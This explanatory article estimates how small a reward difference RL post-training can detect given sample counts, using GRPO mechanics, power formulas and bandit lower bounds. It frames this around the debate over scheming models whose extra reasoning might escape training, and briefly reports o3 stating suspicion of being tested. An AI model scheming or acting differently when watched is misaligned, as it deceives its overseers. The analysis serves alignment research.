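# The smallest reward gap that RL post-training can detect with realistic numbers of samples

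## What is a reward gap, and what would it mean for training to detect one?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of documents. Developers then adapt this pretrained model in a phase called post-training, much of which now consists of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make the better-scored answers more likely. Habits that go along with higher scores also become more common.

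Suppose a model can respond to the same prompts in two ways, one earning an average reward of 0.60 and the other 0.55. The reward gap between the two behaviours, written δ, is 0.05. The optimizer works only from a finite sample of scored answers, in which chance raises or lowers each behaviour's average score. If the gap is small enough, it can't be distinguished from this random variation. The smallest detectable gap depends mostly on how many answers a training run samples and how much their scores vary.

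### One update, step by step

Each round of training begins with a batch of prompts, which the current model answers. The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, which training reports often call a rollout. When a model works as an agent, running tools and reading their output over many turns, the whole attempt counts as one episode. Many methods sample several answers to the same prompt, and the number of answers is called the group size, G. Developers usually set it to 8 or 16 by convention rather than calculation, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on training an early reasoning model, describes using 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 episodes per update.

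An episode's return is the total reward it receives. Most training of this kind gives one score to the whole answer, so reward and return are usually the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it represents qualities such as clarity and helpfulness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a checker, which compares a final number with the known solution or runs a program against a set of tests. A checker typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, which makes the average return on a prompt equal to the pass rate, the probability that the current model solves it.

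A raw score is a poor guide to whether an answer deserves reinforcement, because a score that is excellent on a hard prompt may be mediocre on an easy one. The trainer therefore subtracts a baseline, the return expected on that prompt, and what remains is the advantage. A positive advantage means that the answer did better than the model usually does there. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with that network and takes the average of the group:

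advantage of answer i = (return of answer i − group average) / group standard deviation

The division rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, but not which of its answers become more likely and which become less likely. Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* notes that RLHF usually uses PPO and RLVR usually uses GRPO, but practice varies. For example, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the developers of the open model GLM-5.2 trained it as an agent with a single answer per prompt and a learned baseline.

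The last step changes the model. For every episode there is a direction in the space of parameters that would make that particular answer more likely. The trainer multiplies each direction by the answer's advantage, so that a negative advantage reverses it, and averages over the batch:

g = (1/B) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here B is the number of episodes in the batch, Aᵢ the advantage of episode i, π(yᵢ | xᵢ) the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to prompt xᵢ, and ∇ log π the direction that raises this probability. The result, g, is the policy gradient, an estimate of the parameter change that would raise the average return. The optimizer takes a small step along it, and the next round starts with fresh answers. (PPO and GRPO also limit how far one batch can move the model, which matters little for what follows.)

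Subtracting a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so the effects of adding a constant to every return cancel out on average. The baseline reduces the estimate's variance from batch to batch. Much variance remains, as Lambert explains, because the estimate often uses a small set of randomly sampled answers, and sparse rewards of 0 or 1 make it worse.

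For right-or-wrong scoring, Bay and Yearick prove that one prompt's contribution to the GRPO update equals the average direction of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing. Otherwise the update favours features that are more common among the correct answers than the incorrect ones, whether or not they contributed to success. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so a useless remark in a correct solution is reinforced along with the rest.

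### A direct answer and a detour

A model might sometimes answer directly and sometimes first take a detour, writing a few sentences of reasoning that contribute nothing to the task. The detour appears in a share q of episodes, called its behaviour frequency, and those episodes earn δ less reward on average. Such habits do occur, and their frequency can change a lot during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, on alignment evaluations, the share of o3 samples containing a stated suspicion of being tested rose from 2% early in one stretch of RL to 20.6% later.

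Suppose the model takes the detour in one quarter of episodes, so that q is 0.25. Direct answers are correct 60% of the time and answers with the detour 55%, so δ is 0.05 and the model's overall pass rate is 58.75%. If the trainer knew this pass rate exactly and subtracted it from each reward, without rescaling, the average advantage would be −(1 − q)δ, or −0.0375, for episodes with the detour and +qδ, or +0.0125, for direct ones. Over enough such updates, training discourages the detour.

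No single episode, however, has an advantage of −0.0375. A correct answer gets about +0.41 and an incorrect one about −0.59, with the detour or without it. The cost of the detour exists only as a slight imbalance among these much larger numbers, and a group of 16 answers can easily tip the other way. Here is an invented one:

| | Direct | With detour | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12 | 4 | 16 |
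| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Share correct in this group | 58% | 75% | 62.5% |
| True probability of being correct | 60% | 55% | 58.75% |
| Sum of advantages (before rescaling) | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The group average is 0.625, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.375 and each incorrect one −0.625. The advantages sum to +0.5 for the four detour answers and −0.5 for the twelve direct answers, so this group pushes the model towards the worse behaviour. In terms of the identity above, the detour occurs in 30% of the correct answers and only 17% of the incorrect ones. Over very many groups, it would be less common in correct answers (23%) than in incorrect ones (27%).

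With a gap of five percentage points in favor of the direct answer, the detour still scores better in 38% of groups with twelve direct answers and four detours. The direct answer scores better in 51%, and the two tie in the rest. Compared with no gap, the five-point gap lowers the detour's chance of scoring better in one group only from 45% to 38%, and a gap of a tenth of a percentage point lowers it only from 45.2% to 45.1%.

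Pooling episodes across prompts makes a gap easier to detect, but a very small gap remains hard to see. Suppose an update of 512 episodes contains 128 detours, with the same probabilities on every prompt. The worse behaviour then looks better about one time in six if the gap is 0.05, and 49 times in a hundred if the gap is 0.001. Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, where they wanted to reward the early part of a solution separately by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many succeed. They report that it takes hundreds of samples to tell a beginning that succeeds 55% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. In their simulations of eight beginnings of nearly equal quality, all eight advantages had the right sign less than half the time, even with 512 continuations from each beginning.

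Two features of GRPO increase the role of chance. First, the baseline is itself an estimate (62.5% in the invented group, where the true figure is 58.75%), and every answer in the group shares its error. In small groups this error flips the sign of some advantages, according to *MC-GRPO* (2026). In that paper's experiments, deliberately flipping more signs led to lower final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Second, rescaling gives lucky successes on hard prompts a lot of weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a correct answer is the square root of the ratio of incorrect to correct answers in its group. That is 0.77 in the group above, but 3.9 for the only correct answer among sixteen. If that answer was a lucky guess and happened to contain the detour, training strongly reinforces the detour.

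### Computation, reward and what the sample reveals

The smallest detectable gap matters for a debate about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for the model's own goals. One argument against expecting schemers is that they must do extra reasoning that other models can skip, and that training would remove it. This argument works only if training can detect the small loss of reward that the extra reasoning causes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and grants that such differences could easily be "in the noise".

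For reward to remove extra reasoning, there must be three gaps. The gap in computation is the difference in work done; for example, the extra reasoning might take 200 more tokens than the direct answer. The gap in reward is the difference in average return. The gap in the data is the difference that shows up in the episodes a run happens to sample, and it is the only one the optimizer can act on.

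A gap in computation need not produce a gap in reward. *DeepSeek-R1* first describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, not on how the model reasoned. An answer of 6,200 tokens earned the same reward as an equally correct one of 6,000. The extra tokens would have lowered reward only indirectly, for instance by leading the model into mistakes or by using up tokens it needed to finish before the length limit, which was 32,768 tokens for most of the run. Extra computation can even raise reward. Answers grew steadily longer during that training, and only the reward drove the change, so extra computation in itself was evidently no handicap. If the developers had subtracted a penalty for length, a gap in computation would have been a gap in reward by construction.

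Carlsmith notes that a speed cost might also influence training without any loss of reward, if the training process had some built-in preference for models that compute less. A reward gap doesn't capture this separate mechanism, because it measures only differences in score.

The second gap does not guarantee the third either. In the invented group, the true gap was 0.05 against the detour, but the observed gap was 0.17 in its favour. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes the true reward gap between an answer and its group's average from the gap that GRPO observes, which is noisy because the judge is unreliable. If the judge's errors have the same spread as the true rewards, the paper's formula implies that an answer one standard deviation from the average of a group of 16 gets an advantage of the right sign about 85% of the time. Most answers are closer to the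 average and get the right sign less often. An exact checker removes the judge's errors, but the observed gap still depends on which answers the model happens to produce.

A training run detects a reward gap if its episodes, taken together, favour the better behaviour with some stated probability well above one half. Detection has to be defined by a probability because the training loop contains no test with a yes-or-no result. Every batch with any contrast in reward changes the model, so the detour becomes slightly more or less frequent whether or not the evidence is good. The detectable gap is the smallest gap that a run can detect in this sense. It shrinks slowly as the run grows, because halving the gap quadruples the number of episodes needed.

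## How many episodes does it take to tell two average rewards apart?

Halving the gap between two average rewards quadruples the number of episodes needed to detect it. If single returns have variance σ², the average of n independent returns has variance σ²/n and a typical error of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes. Comparing two behaviours involves two averages, each with its own error, and the gap has to be large relative to their combined error.

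### From the standard error to a number of episodes

Suppose a run samples N episodes and a behaviour such as the detour appears in a share q of them. One average then rests on qN episodes and the other on (1 − q)N. If the episodes are independent, the variances of the two averages add up:

σ²/(qN) + σ²/((1 − q)N) = σ²/(q(1 − q)N)

The square root of this sum is the standard error of the difference, the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one:

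standard error = σ/√(q(1 − q)N)

For the update of 512 episodes with 128 detours, σ is about 0.49 and the standard error of the measured gap is 0.05. The true gap was also 0.05, so the worse behaviour looked better about one time in six.

If two behaviours earn exactly the same reward on average, the observed gap will still be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in one direction or the other, in 5% of samples. A researcher who counts only gaps beyond that threshold as evidence will therefore raise a false alarm in 5% of such comparisons. This rate is called the significance level, and 5% is the usual convention.

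The threshold guards against false alarms, but it also hides real gaps. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass it only half the time, since chance pushes the observed gap down as often as up. The probability that a true gap passes is the power of the test, and the usual target is 80%. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre, so the true gap has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for N gives

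N = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / (q(1 − q) δ²)

The squared bracket is about 7.85. Economists use the same formula to plan field experiments. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives the formula with q replaced by the share of people who receive the programme.

For a behaviour that appears in half of all episodes, q(1 − q) is 0.25 and the requirement becomes

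N ≈ 31.4 σ²/δ²

Turned round, the formula gives the detectable gap of a run with N episodes:

δ ≈ 5.6 σ/√N

In the detour example, where q is 0.25, detection by this strict criterion takes about 4,100 episodes, or eight updates of 512. A lenient criterion of one standard error, at which the observed gap has the right sign about 84% of the time, divides the number of episodes by 7.85, and that number still depends on δ in the same way. Teng and colleagues reported that telling a 55% success rate from a 60% one takes hundreds of samples. This fits the lenient criterion, since the difference reaches one standard error at 195 samples from each beginning and 2.8 standard errors only at about 1,530.

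### What small gaps and rare behaviours cost

With right-or-wrong scoring, the return variance σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. The table gives the number of episodes needed in this case under the strict criterion.

| Reward gap | Behaviour in 50% of episodes | In 10% | In 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 785 | 2,180 | 19,800 |
| 1 point | 78,500 | 218,000 | 1.98 million |
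| 0.1 points | 7.85 million | 21.8 million | 198 million |
| 0.01 points | 785 million | 2.18 billion | 19.8 billion |

Each row's gap is a tenth of the one above it and takes a hundred times as many episodes to detect. With an even split, the smallest detectable gap is 2.8 points for 10,000 episodes, 0.28 points for a million and 0.028 points for a hundred million.

Every entry shrinks in proportion to the variance. At a pass rate of 90% the variance is 0.09, which cuts the requirement by almost two thirds, and at 99% it is 0.0099, which cuts it by a factor of 25. Controlling for anything that predicts the return has a similar effect, because it reduces the variance left to average out. Development Impact's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*, a post on a World Bank blog, therefore defines σ as the spread of the residual, which is what remains after accounting for known predictors. In RL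 post-training the obvious predictor is the prompt, and the variance that remains once the prompt is fixed depends on the mix of easy and hard prompts.

The gap in the formula is an average over all prompts, so a loss of reward on only some of them is diluted. J-PAL describes the equivalent problem in field trials: if only half of the people offered a programme take it up, the trial needs four times as many participants. If the detour lowers the reward by ten points on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the rest, the average gap is one point, and detecting it across all prompts takes 78,500 episodes. Detecting the ten-point gap on the affected prompts alone takes 785 episodes, which a run collects after 7,850 in total. A concentrated loss is therefore easier to detect than an evenly spread one with the same average, provided that training can adjust the behaviour separately on the affected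 prompts.

Gaps are harder to detect for rare behaviours because the smaller group determines most of the error. When a behaviour appears in 1% of episodes, the average return with it uses only one hundredth of the data, and estimating the other average more precisely hardly helps. The factor q(1 − q) falls from 0.25 for an even split to 0.0099, so a run needs about 25 times as many episodes. Most of the added episodes don't contain the behaviour. To detect a gap of one point, a run needs about 39,000 occurrences of the behaviour if it appears in half of the episodes. If it appears in 1% of them, the run needs only about 20,000 occurrences but has to sample 1.98 million episodes to collect them.

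The factor is symmetrical, so a behaviour that appears in 99% of episodes is as hard to assess as one that appears in 1%, because episodes without it are scarce. At q = 1 the factor is zero, and no number of episodes is enough. If the model took the detour every time, its pass rate would be 55% instead of 60%, and the baseline would settle at 55% as well. Correct answers would have an advantage of +0.45 and incorrect ones −0.55, which averages to zero over all episodes. Because every episode would include the detour, we couldn't tell from the returns what a direct answer would have earned, even if the detour lowered the pass rate by fifty points instead of five.

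### Behaviours that vary by degree

Reasoning length is not simply present or absent. Every answer has some length, and the natural question is how the return changes as the length increases. Let b be the change in average return per extra token, and let s be the standard deviation of length across episodes. Fitting a straight line through returns and lengths estimates b with a standard error of about σ/(s√N). Requiring the true slope to be 2.8 standard errors, as before, gives

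N ≈ 7.85/ρ², where ρ² = b²s²/σ²

ρ² is the share of return variance that the behaviour explains, which equals the squared correlation between length and return. The approximation holds when this share is small, as it is in the cases of interest. If the behaviour is either present or absent, its variance is q(1 − q), so it explains a share q(1 − q)δ²/σ² of the return variance, which gives the earlier formula. With an even split and σ² = 0.25, a one-point gap (δ = 0.01) explains 0.01% of the return variance.

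The formula can be applied to reasoning length. Suppose every additional 1,000 tokens of reasoning lower the pass rate by one point, and lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. The explained share is 0.01²/0.25, or 0.0004, and detection takes about 19,600 episodes. If the standard deviation is only 200 tokens, the effect per token is the same but the requirement rises 25-fold, to about 490,000 episodes. When lengths vary less, training has fewer comparisons between more and less reasoning, and if the model spends exactly 200 extra tokens every time, it has none.

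Explained shares this small occur in advertising research. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley) describes an experiment with 1,577,256 customers of a North American retailer. Yahoo randomly assigned 81% of the customers to see the retailer's advertisements and withheld the advertisements from the rest. Sales were nearly 5% higher in the assigned group, enough to make the campaign very profitable, but the difference was not statistically significant. In any given week 95% of customers bought nothing, and the purchases of the others varied widely. The experiment had only 21% power to detect an effect just large enough to pay for the campaign. By the formula above, such an effect explains slightly less than a millionth of the variance in sales, and 80% power would have required about nine million people. The problem is common in the industry. *The Unfavorable Economics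 of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 large field experiments and found that the standard deviation of individual sales was often ten times the average.

The retail experiment also illustrates an error that more data cannot remove. When the researchers ignored the control group and compared customers who had happened to see the advertisements with those who had not, the estimated effect was three times as large as in the experiment and had the opposite sign. People who browsed Yahoo more saw more advertisements and, for unrelated reasons, bought less from this retailer. The same error can arise when estimating the effect of reasoning length, because models tend to reason for longer on hard prompts, where they also fail more often. In a comparison across prompts, the effect of difficulty would look like an effect of length. Subtracting a baseline for each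 prompt guards against this.

### Could a cleverer algorithm need fewer episodes?

All these numbers assume that we sample a fixed number of episodes, average the returns and compare. A better algorithm might use early results to decide which behaviour to sample next and when to stop. Theorists study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each arm gives random rewards with an unknown average, and a learner chooses which arm to pull next based on the rewards so far. Here the arms are the two behaviours, each pull is an episode, and the learner has to identify the arm with the higher average reward.

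Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved a limit that applies to every such learner. In their setting each arm is a coin that pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and all tosses are independent. The learner may choose coins on the basis of everything seen so far, may randomise, and may stop whenever it likes. It must, however, be reliable: whatever the true probabilities are, it must name a coin within ε of the best one with a probability of at least 1 − η, where η is a small permitted chance of error. (Without this condition a learner that always names the first coin would need no tosses at all, and would be right whenever the first coin happened to be best.) For n coins and any reliable learner, there are probabilities for which

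expected number of tosses ≥ c₁ (n/ε²) log(c₂/η)

with positive constants c₁ and c₂. A refined version of the theorem depends on the actual probabilities. In it, a coin that falls short of the best by more than ε contributes a term proportional to one over its squared gap, if its probability is not too far below the best. An algorithm that Even-Dar and colleagues had published in 2002 achieves the rate n/ε², so the limit is tight up to a constant. Knowing the probabilities in advance, without knowing which coin has which, does not remove the factor 1/ε² either.

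The constants in the 2004 proof are too loose to plan with. For two coins, a tolerance of one percentage point and an error chance just under 0.5%, they show only that at least about 100 tosses are needed. The theorem is still useful here because it shows how the required number of tosses scales and because it covers so many algorithms.

### Why the square cannot be avoided

A coin that is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time shows why. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 1.02, and each tail multiplies them by 0.98. If the coin is biased, heads are only slightly more frequent than tails, so the two effects nearly cancel. Each toss moves the log odds by about 0.02 up or down, but the average movement towards the truth is only 0.0002. At that rate, going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes about 23,000 tosses. For a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, each toss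 moves the log odds a tenth as far, and the imbalance between heads and tails is also a tenth as large. Average progress is therefore a hundred times slower, and the same confidence takes 2.3 million tosses.

Statisticians call this average progress per observation the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses it to prove a lower bound on the number of tosses any decision rule needs to tell two coins apart. The divergence adds up across independent tosses, and a standard inequality uses the total to limit how much the rule's behavior can differ between the coins. If the coins land heads with probabilities ½ and (1 + ε)/2, the chance of any given verdict differs by at most ε√T after T tosses. A rule that is right 99% of the time for both coins needs a difference of at least 0.98, and the textbook concludes that T must exceed 1/(4ε²).

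A learner that can choose which of two arms to pull still needs many samples when the gap between their average rewards is small. We can picture a table that lists in advance the reward of every possible pull. An adaptive algorithm chooses which cell to uncover next, but each cell provides only an amount of information proportional to the squared gap.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, obtained a limit with exact constants for two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with the same known variance. Their proof compares the true situation with an imaginary one in which the other arm is better. A reliable learner must usually name the first arm in the true situation and hardly ever in the imaginary one. To behave so differently, it has to collect at least log(1/(2.4η)) units of information that distinguish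 the two. The hardest alternative to rule out moves both averages to their midpoint and makes the worse arm better by a hair. Each average then shifts by δ/2, for which a pull supplies (δ/2)²/(2σ²), or δ²/(8σ²), units. Dividing the information required by the information per pull gives

expected number of episodes ≥ (8σ²/δ²) log(1/(2.4η))

For a gap of one point, a variance of 0.25 and a 1% chance of error, the limit is about 75,000 episodes, compared with 78,500 in the table above. The standards differ because the table assumes a fixed sample planned for one particular gap, while the bandit learner must be reliable for every gap without knowing its size. Still, a cleverer procedure evidently would not need far fewer episodes than the simple one.

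A training run is closer to a second setting that Kaufmann and colleagues analyse, in which the number of episodes, N, is fixed and the learner tries to minimise the chance of error. For normally distributed rewards, the same constant applies. The chance of error can fall no faster than exp(−Nδ²/(8σ²)), apart from factors that matter less and less as N grows. In their simulations of a one-point gap with a variance of 0.25, each repeated a million times, some stopping rules ran about three times as long as others at similar error rates. A well-designed rule can therefore help, but the savings are small compared with the effect of a gap ten times smaller, which requires a hundred times as many episodes.

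Early stopping saves more when the learner already knows the two averages and only has to find out which arm has which. The best sequential test then needs on average a quarter as many episodes as a fixed-size test, but the number still grows as 1/δ². If the arms have different variances, sampling the noisier one more often at most halves the number of episodes needed. For two arms with right-or-wrong rewards and a fixed number of episodes, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) proved in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* that any algorithm that does better than equal sampling for one pair of success rates does worse for another, measured by how fast the error probability falls as the number of episodes grows. Adaptive methods are more useful when there are many arms. *Box Thirding* (2026) describes one that samples all remaining arms equally and discards the worse half after each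 round. It uses few episodes on clearly inferior arms, but it still has to tell the last two apart.

### Where the bandit limits do not bind

The limits assume that the arms are unrelated and that the learner sees only rewards, and neither assumption fits a language model perfectly. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that when a known structure links the arms, rewards from one arm carry information about others. For example, if a detour lowers reward only by making answers longer, then every variation in length, whatever its cause, is evidence of how much the detour lowers reward. A model whose parameters govern length in general could learn from all of this variation, so its effective sample would be larger than the number of episodes with the detour. The number of episodes needed would still grow with the inverse square of the reward gap, because the standard error of the slope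 of return against length also shrinks as 1/√N.

A trainer can reduce the number of episodes needed further by changing what the reward measures. For example, a length penalty widens the reward gap itself and may add little variance, because the token count of a finished answer has no sampling error.

The bandit learner also has an advantage over RL post-training because it can choose which arm to pull, and with equal variances it does best to divide its pulls about evenly. An ordinary trainer samples from the current model, so each behaviour appears only as often as the model happens to produce it. If a detour appears in one episode of a hundred, a bandit algorithm would give half its episodes to the detour and need 78,500 in total to detect a one-point gap. The trainer would need 1.98 million.

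## Is it better to sample more prompts or more answers per prompt?

With a fixed number of episodes, sampling more prompts is better than sampling more answers per prompt if the expected return on each prompt is already known. GRPO has to estimate that return from the group of answers, which makes very small groups inefficient. The best group size therefore balances the number of prompts against the accuracy of this estimate, and under plausible assumptions it is close to the 8 or 16 answers that developers choose by convention.

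### Hard prompts and bad luck

Returns differ between episodes for two reasons. Some prompts are harder than others, and on any one prompt the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The two sources of variance add up:

σ² = variance of pass rates across prompts + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the pass rate on a single prompt, and the last term is the within-prompt variance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates the variance between and within prompts for pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average pass rate is then 1/2, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance of the pass rates is 1/12. The average of p² is 1/3, so the within-prompt variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Differences in difficulty between prompts therefore account for a third of the total variance, and chance variation between answers to the same prompt accounts for the other two thirds.

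Using each prompt's pass rate as the baseline removes the noise due to prompt difficulty, because the average advantage is then zero for every prompt. With this baseline, detecting a one-point gap by the strict criterion takes 52,300 episodes instead of 78,500 for a behaviour that appears in half of all episodes.

Real training sets can be more polarised. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) sampled eight answers to each of 37,970 mathematics problems from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, before any RL. The model failed all eight times on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded all eight times on 17.1%. The remaining half of the problems supply nearly all of the within-prompt variance, which is therefore at most about 0.12. The total variance is 0.24 at the model's 39% success rate, so a per-prompt baseline removes at least about half of it. Detection doesn't become easier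 to the same extent, because a detour cannot lower a pass rate that is already zero, and such problems dilute the average gap.

### What a group average costs

GRPO estimates a prompt's pass rate from the same answers it scores against that estimate. The deviations of G returns from their average must sum to zero, so any G − 1 of them determine the last one, and the group loses one degree of freedom. A group of G answers therefore carries as much information about the reward gap as G − 1 answers with a known baseline.

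We can check this for pairs. A pair of answers is informative about the detour only if exactly one contains it, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). The difference between the two returns has twice the variance of a single return. The two factors of 2 cancel, so a pair provides as much information as one episode with a known baseline.

Writing σ_w² for the within-prompt variance, the strict criterion becomes

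N ≈ 7.85 σ_w² / (q(1 − q) δ²) × G/(G − 1)

The loss is half of the episodes at G = 2, an eighth at G = 8 and a sixteenth at G = 16. In the example with evenly spread pass rates, detecting a one-point gap takes about 105,000 episodes in pairs, 59,800 in groups of 8 and 55,800 in groups of 16. A single baseline shared by all prompts needs 78,500, which is fewer than pairs need and about the same as groups of three.

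*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) derives the variance of the policy gradient contribution from one prompt with G answers, assuming that an answer's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient. If each answer's baseline is the average reward of the other answers, the variance is proportional to 1/(G − 1). If the baseline is the average of the whole group, the variance is proportional to (G − 1)/G². The second variance is smaller only because including an answer in its own baseline multiplies its advantage by (G − 1)/G. This shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so the noise relative to the signal is the same in both cases, equivalent to averaging over G − 1 answers.

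Other ways of estimating the baseline partly avoid this problem. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) sample two answers per prompt and fit a small linear model that predicts the expected return from the language model's activations. The baseline for each answer comes from the activations of the other, because a baseline that depended on the answer would bias the gradient. They also describe an earlier method, by Zeng and colleagues, which takes a weighted average of the mean returns of the group and the whole batch.

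### When the gap differs between prompts

A detour might lower the reward by ten points on some prompts, not change it on others, and raise it on a few. A run that samples few prompts can draw an unrepresentative set, and sampling more answers to those prompts won't correct the error.

Miller gives a formula that separates the two kinds of error. It concerns an evaluation that compares two models, A and B, on the same n questions, with K_A and K_B answers per question:

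n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' within-question variances, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between them. The same formula applies to two behaviours of one model if an experimenter can request each behaviour on every prompt. Sampling more answers per question reduces the terms that contain K but does not change ω².

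In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, both within-question variances are 1/6, and the evaluation has 198 questions. Raising the number of answers per model and question from one to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. It also raises the total from 396 answers to 3,960. If we spread those 3,960 answers over 1,980 questions instead, with one answer per model, the detectable gap falls to 4.2 points. With only 198 questions, even unlimited answers could not bring it below 6.6. (Miller's stated assumptions actually imply an ω² of 1/12, which changes the four figures to 12.9, 6.8, 4.1 and 5.7 but not their order.)

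An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore prefer new questions whenever they are available. A GRPO trainer faces the same variation between prompts but also pays for the group baseline, which favours larger groups. For N episodes in groups of G, the squared standard error of the measured gap is approximately

(1/N) × [ G ω² + (G/(G − 1)) × σ_w²/(q(1 − q)) ]

As the group size grows, the first term increases because the same number of episodes covers fewer prompts, and the second decreases because the baseline becomes more accurate. The table gives the detectable gap, in percentage points, for 102,400 episodes with evenly spread pass rates and a behaviour that appears half the time. In the last column, the gap has a standard deviation of ten points across prompts.

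| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Same gap on every prompt | Gap varies between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with a known baseline | 102,400 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 51,200 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 200 | 0.72 | 2.11 |

The best group size is about 1 + σ_w/(ω√(q(1 − q))), or 9 in the last column. It rises to about 42 if the gap varies by only two points between prompts, and also if it varies by ten points but the behaviour appears in just 1% of episodes. However, the detectable gap hardly changes between 8 and 16 answers per prompt, and no choice of group size affects it nearly as much as a tenfold change in N.

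Variation between prompts adds error only when the prompts are a sample from a larger set. If a run samples every prompt in its training set equally often, its estimate of the average gap on that set has no error from the choice of prompts. This error remains for a single update, for a run that covers only part of its data, and for any conclusion about prompts outside the training set.

Prompts can also be related, such as several questions about one text, and then there are fewer independent prompts than the total count. Miller reports that accounting for these groups made the standard error of a model's average score three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

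### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

Unanimous groups, in which all answers earn the same reward, contribute nothing to a GRPO update. A group of G answers to a prompt with pass rate p is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When Koyluoglu drew prompts at random, 62% of groups were unanimous with 4 answers, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. The decline is slow because most unanimous groups come from prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

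*DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposes a filter called dynamic sampling. The trainer samples a group of answers for each prompt, drops the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without the filter, fewer prompts affect each update as the model learns to solve more of them every time, and the updates become noisier. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised the system's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

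The formula for N already accounts for unanimous groups, so reducing the number of episodes because of them would count their effect twice. Prompts that the model always or never solves contribute zero to the average of p(1 − p). Small groups are also unanimous more often, which is how the lost degree of freedom shows up when scores are right or wrong. For example, a pair of answers is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The squared deviations from the pair's average sum to one half if it is mixed and zero otherwise, so the expected sum is p(1 − p), the same as a single episode with a known baseline gives.

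Filtering out unanimous groups doesn't change this total either, because they add zero to the sum that forms the update. Refilling the batch does add information, because the model generates more episodes.

We can count the required episodes, N, in two consistent ways. The first counts all generated episodes and uses the variance and gap averaged over all prompts. The second counts only the episodes the filter keeps and uses the variance and gap averaged over the mixed groups, where both are larger. With evenly spread pass rates and groups of 8, seven ninths of groups are mixed, and their average variance and average observed gap are each 9/7 of the overall figures. Since N depends on the variance divided by the squared gap, detecting a one-point overall gap requires 59,800 generated episodes or 46,500 kept ones. Both figures describe the same run, so comparing the 46,500 kept episodes with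 a requirement of 59,800 would adjust for the unanimous groups twice.

This mistake is easy to make with published figures. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the steps reported for runs with dynamic sampling are learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of that, for example five times as many. In Koyluoglu's runs, the filter required generating 137 episodes for every 64 that the trainer used. Multiplying optimizer steps by prompts and group size counts only the 64. If we then assume a gap averaged over all prompts, we overstate the detectable gap by a factor of about 1.5. This factor also changes during a run. Bay and Yearick find that the discarded share rises as the model answers more prompts correctly every time, then levels off below one because some prompts still get both right and wrong answers.

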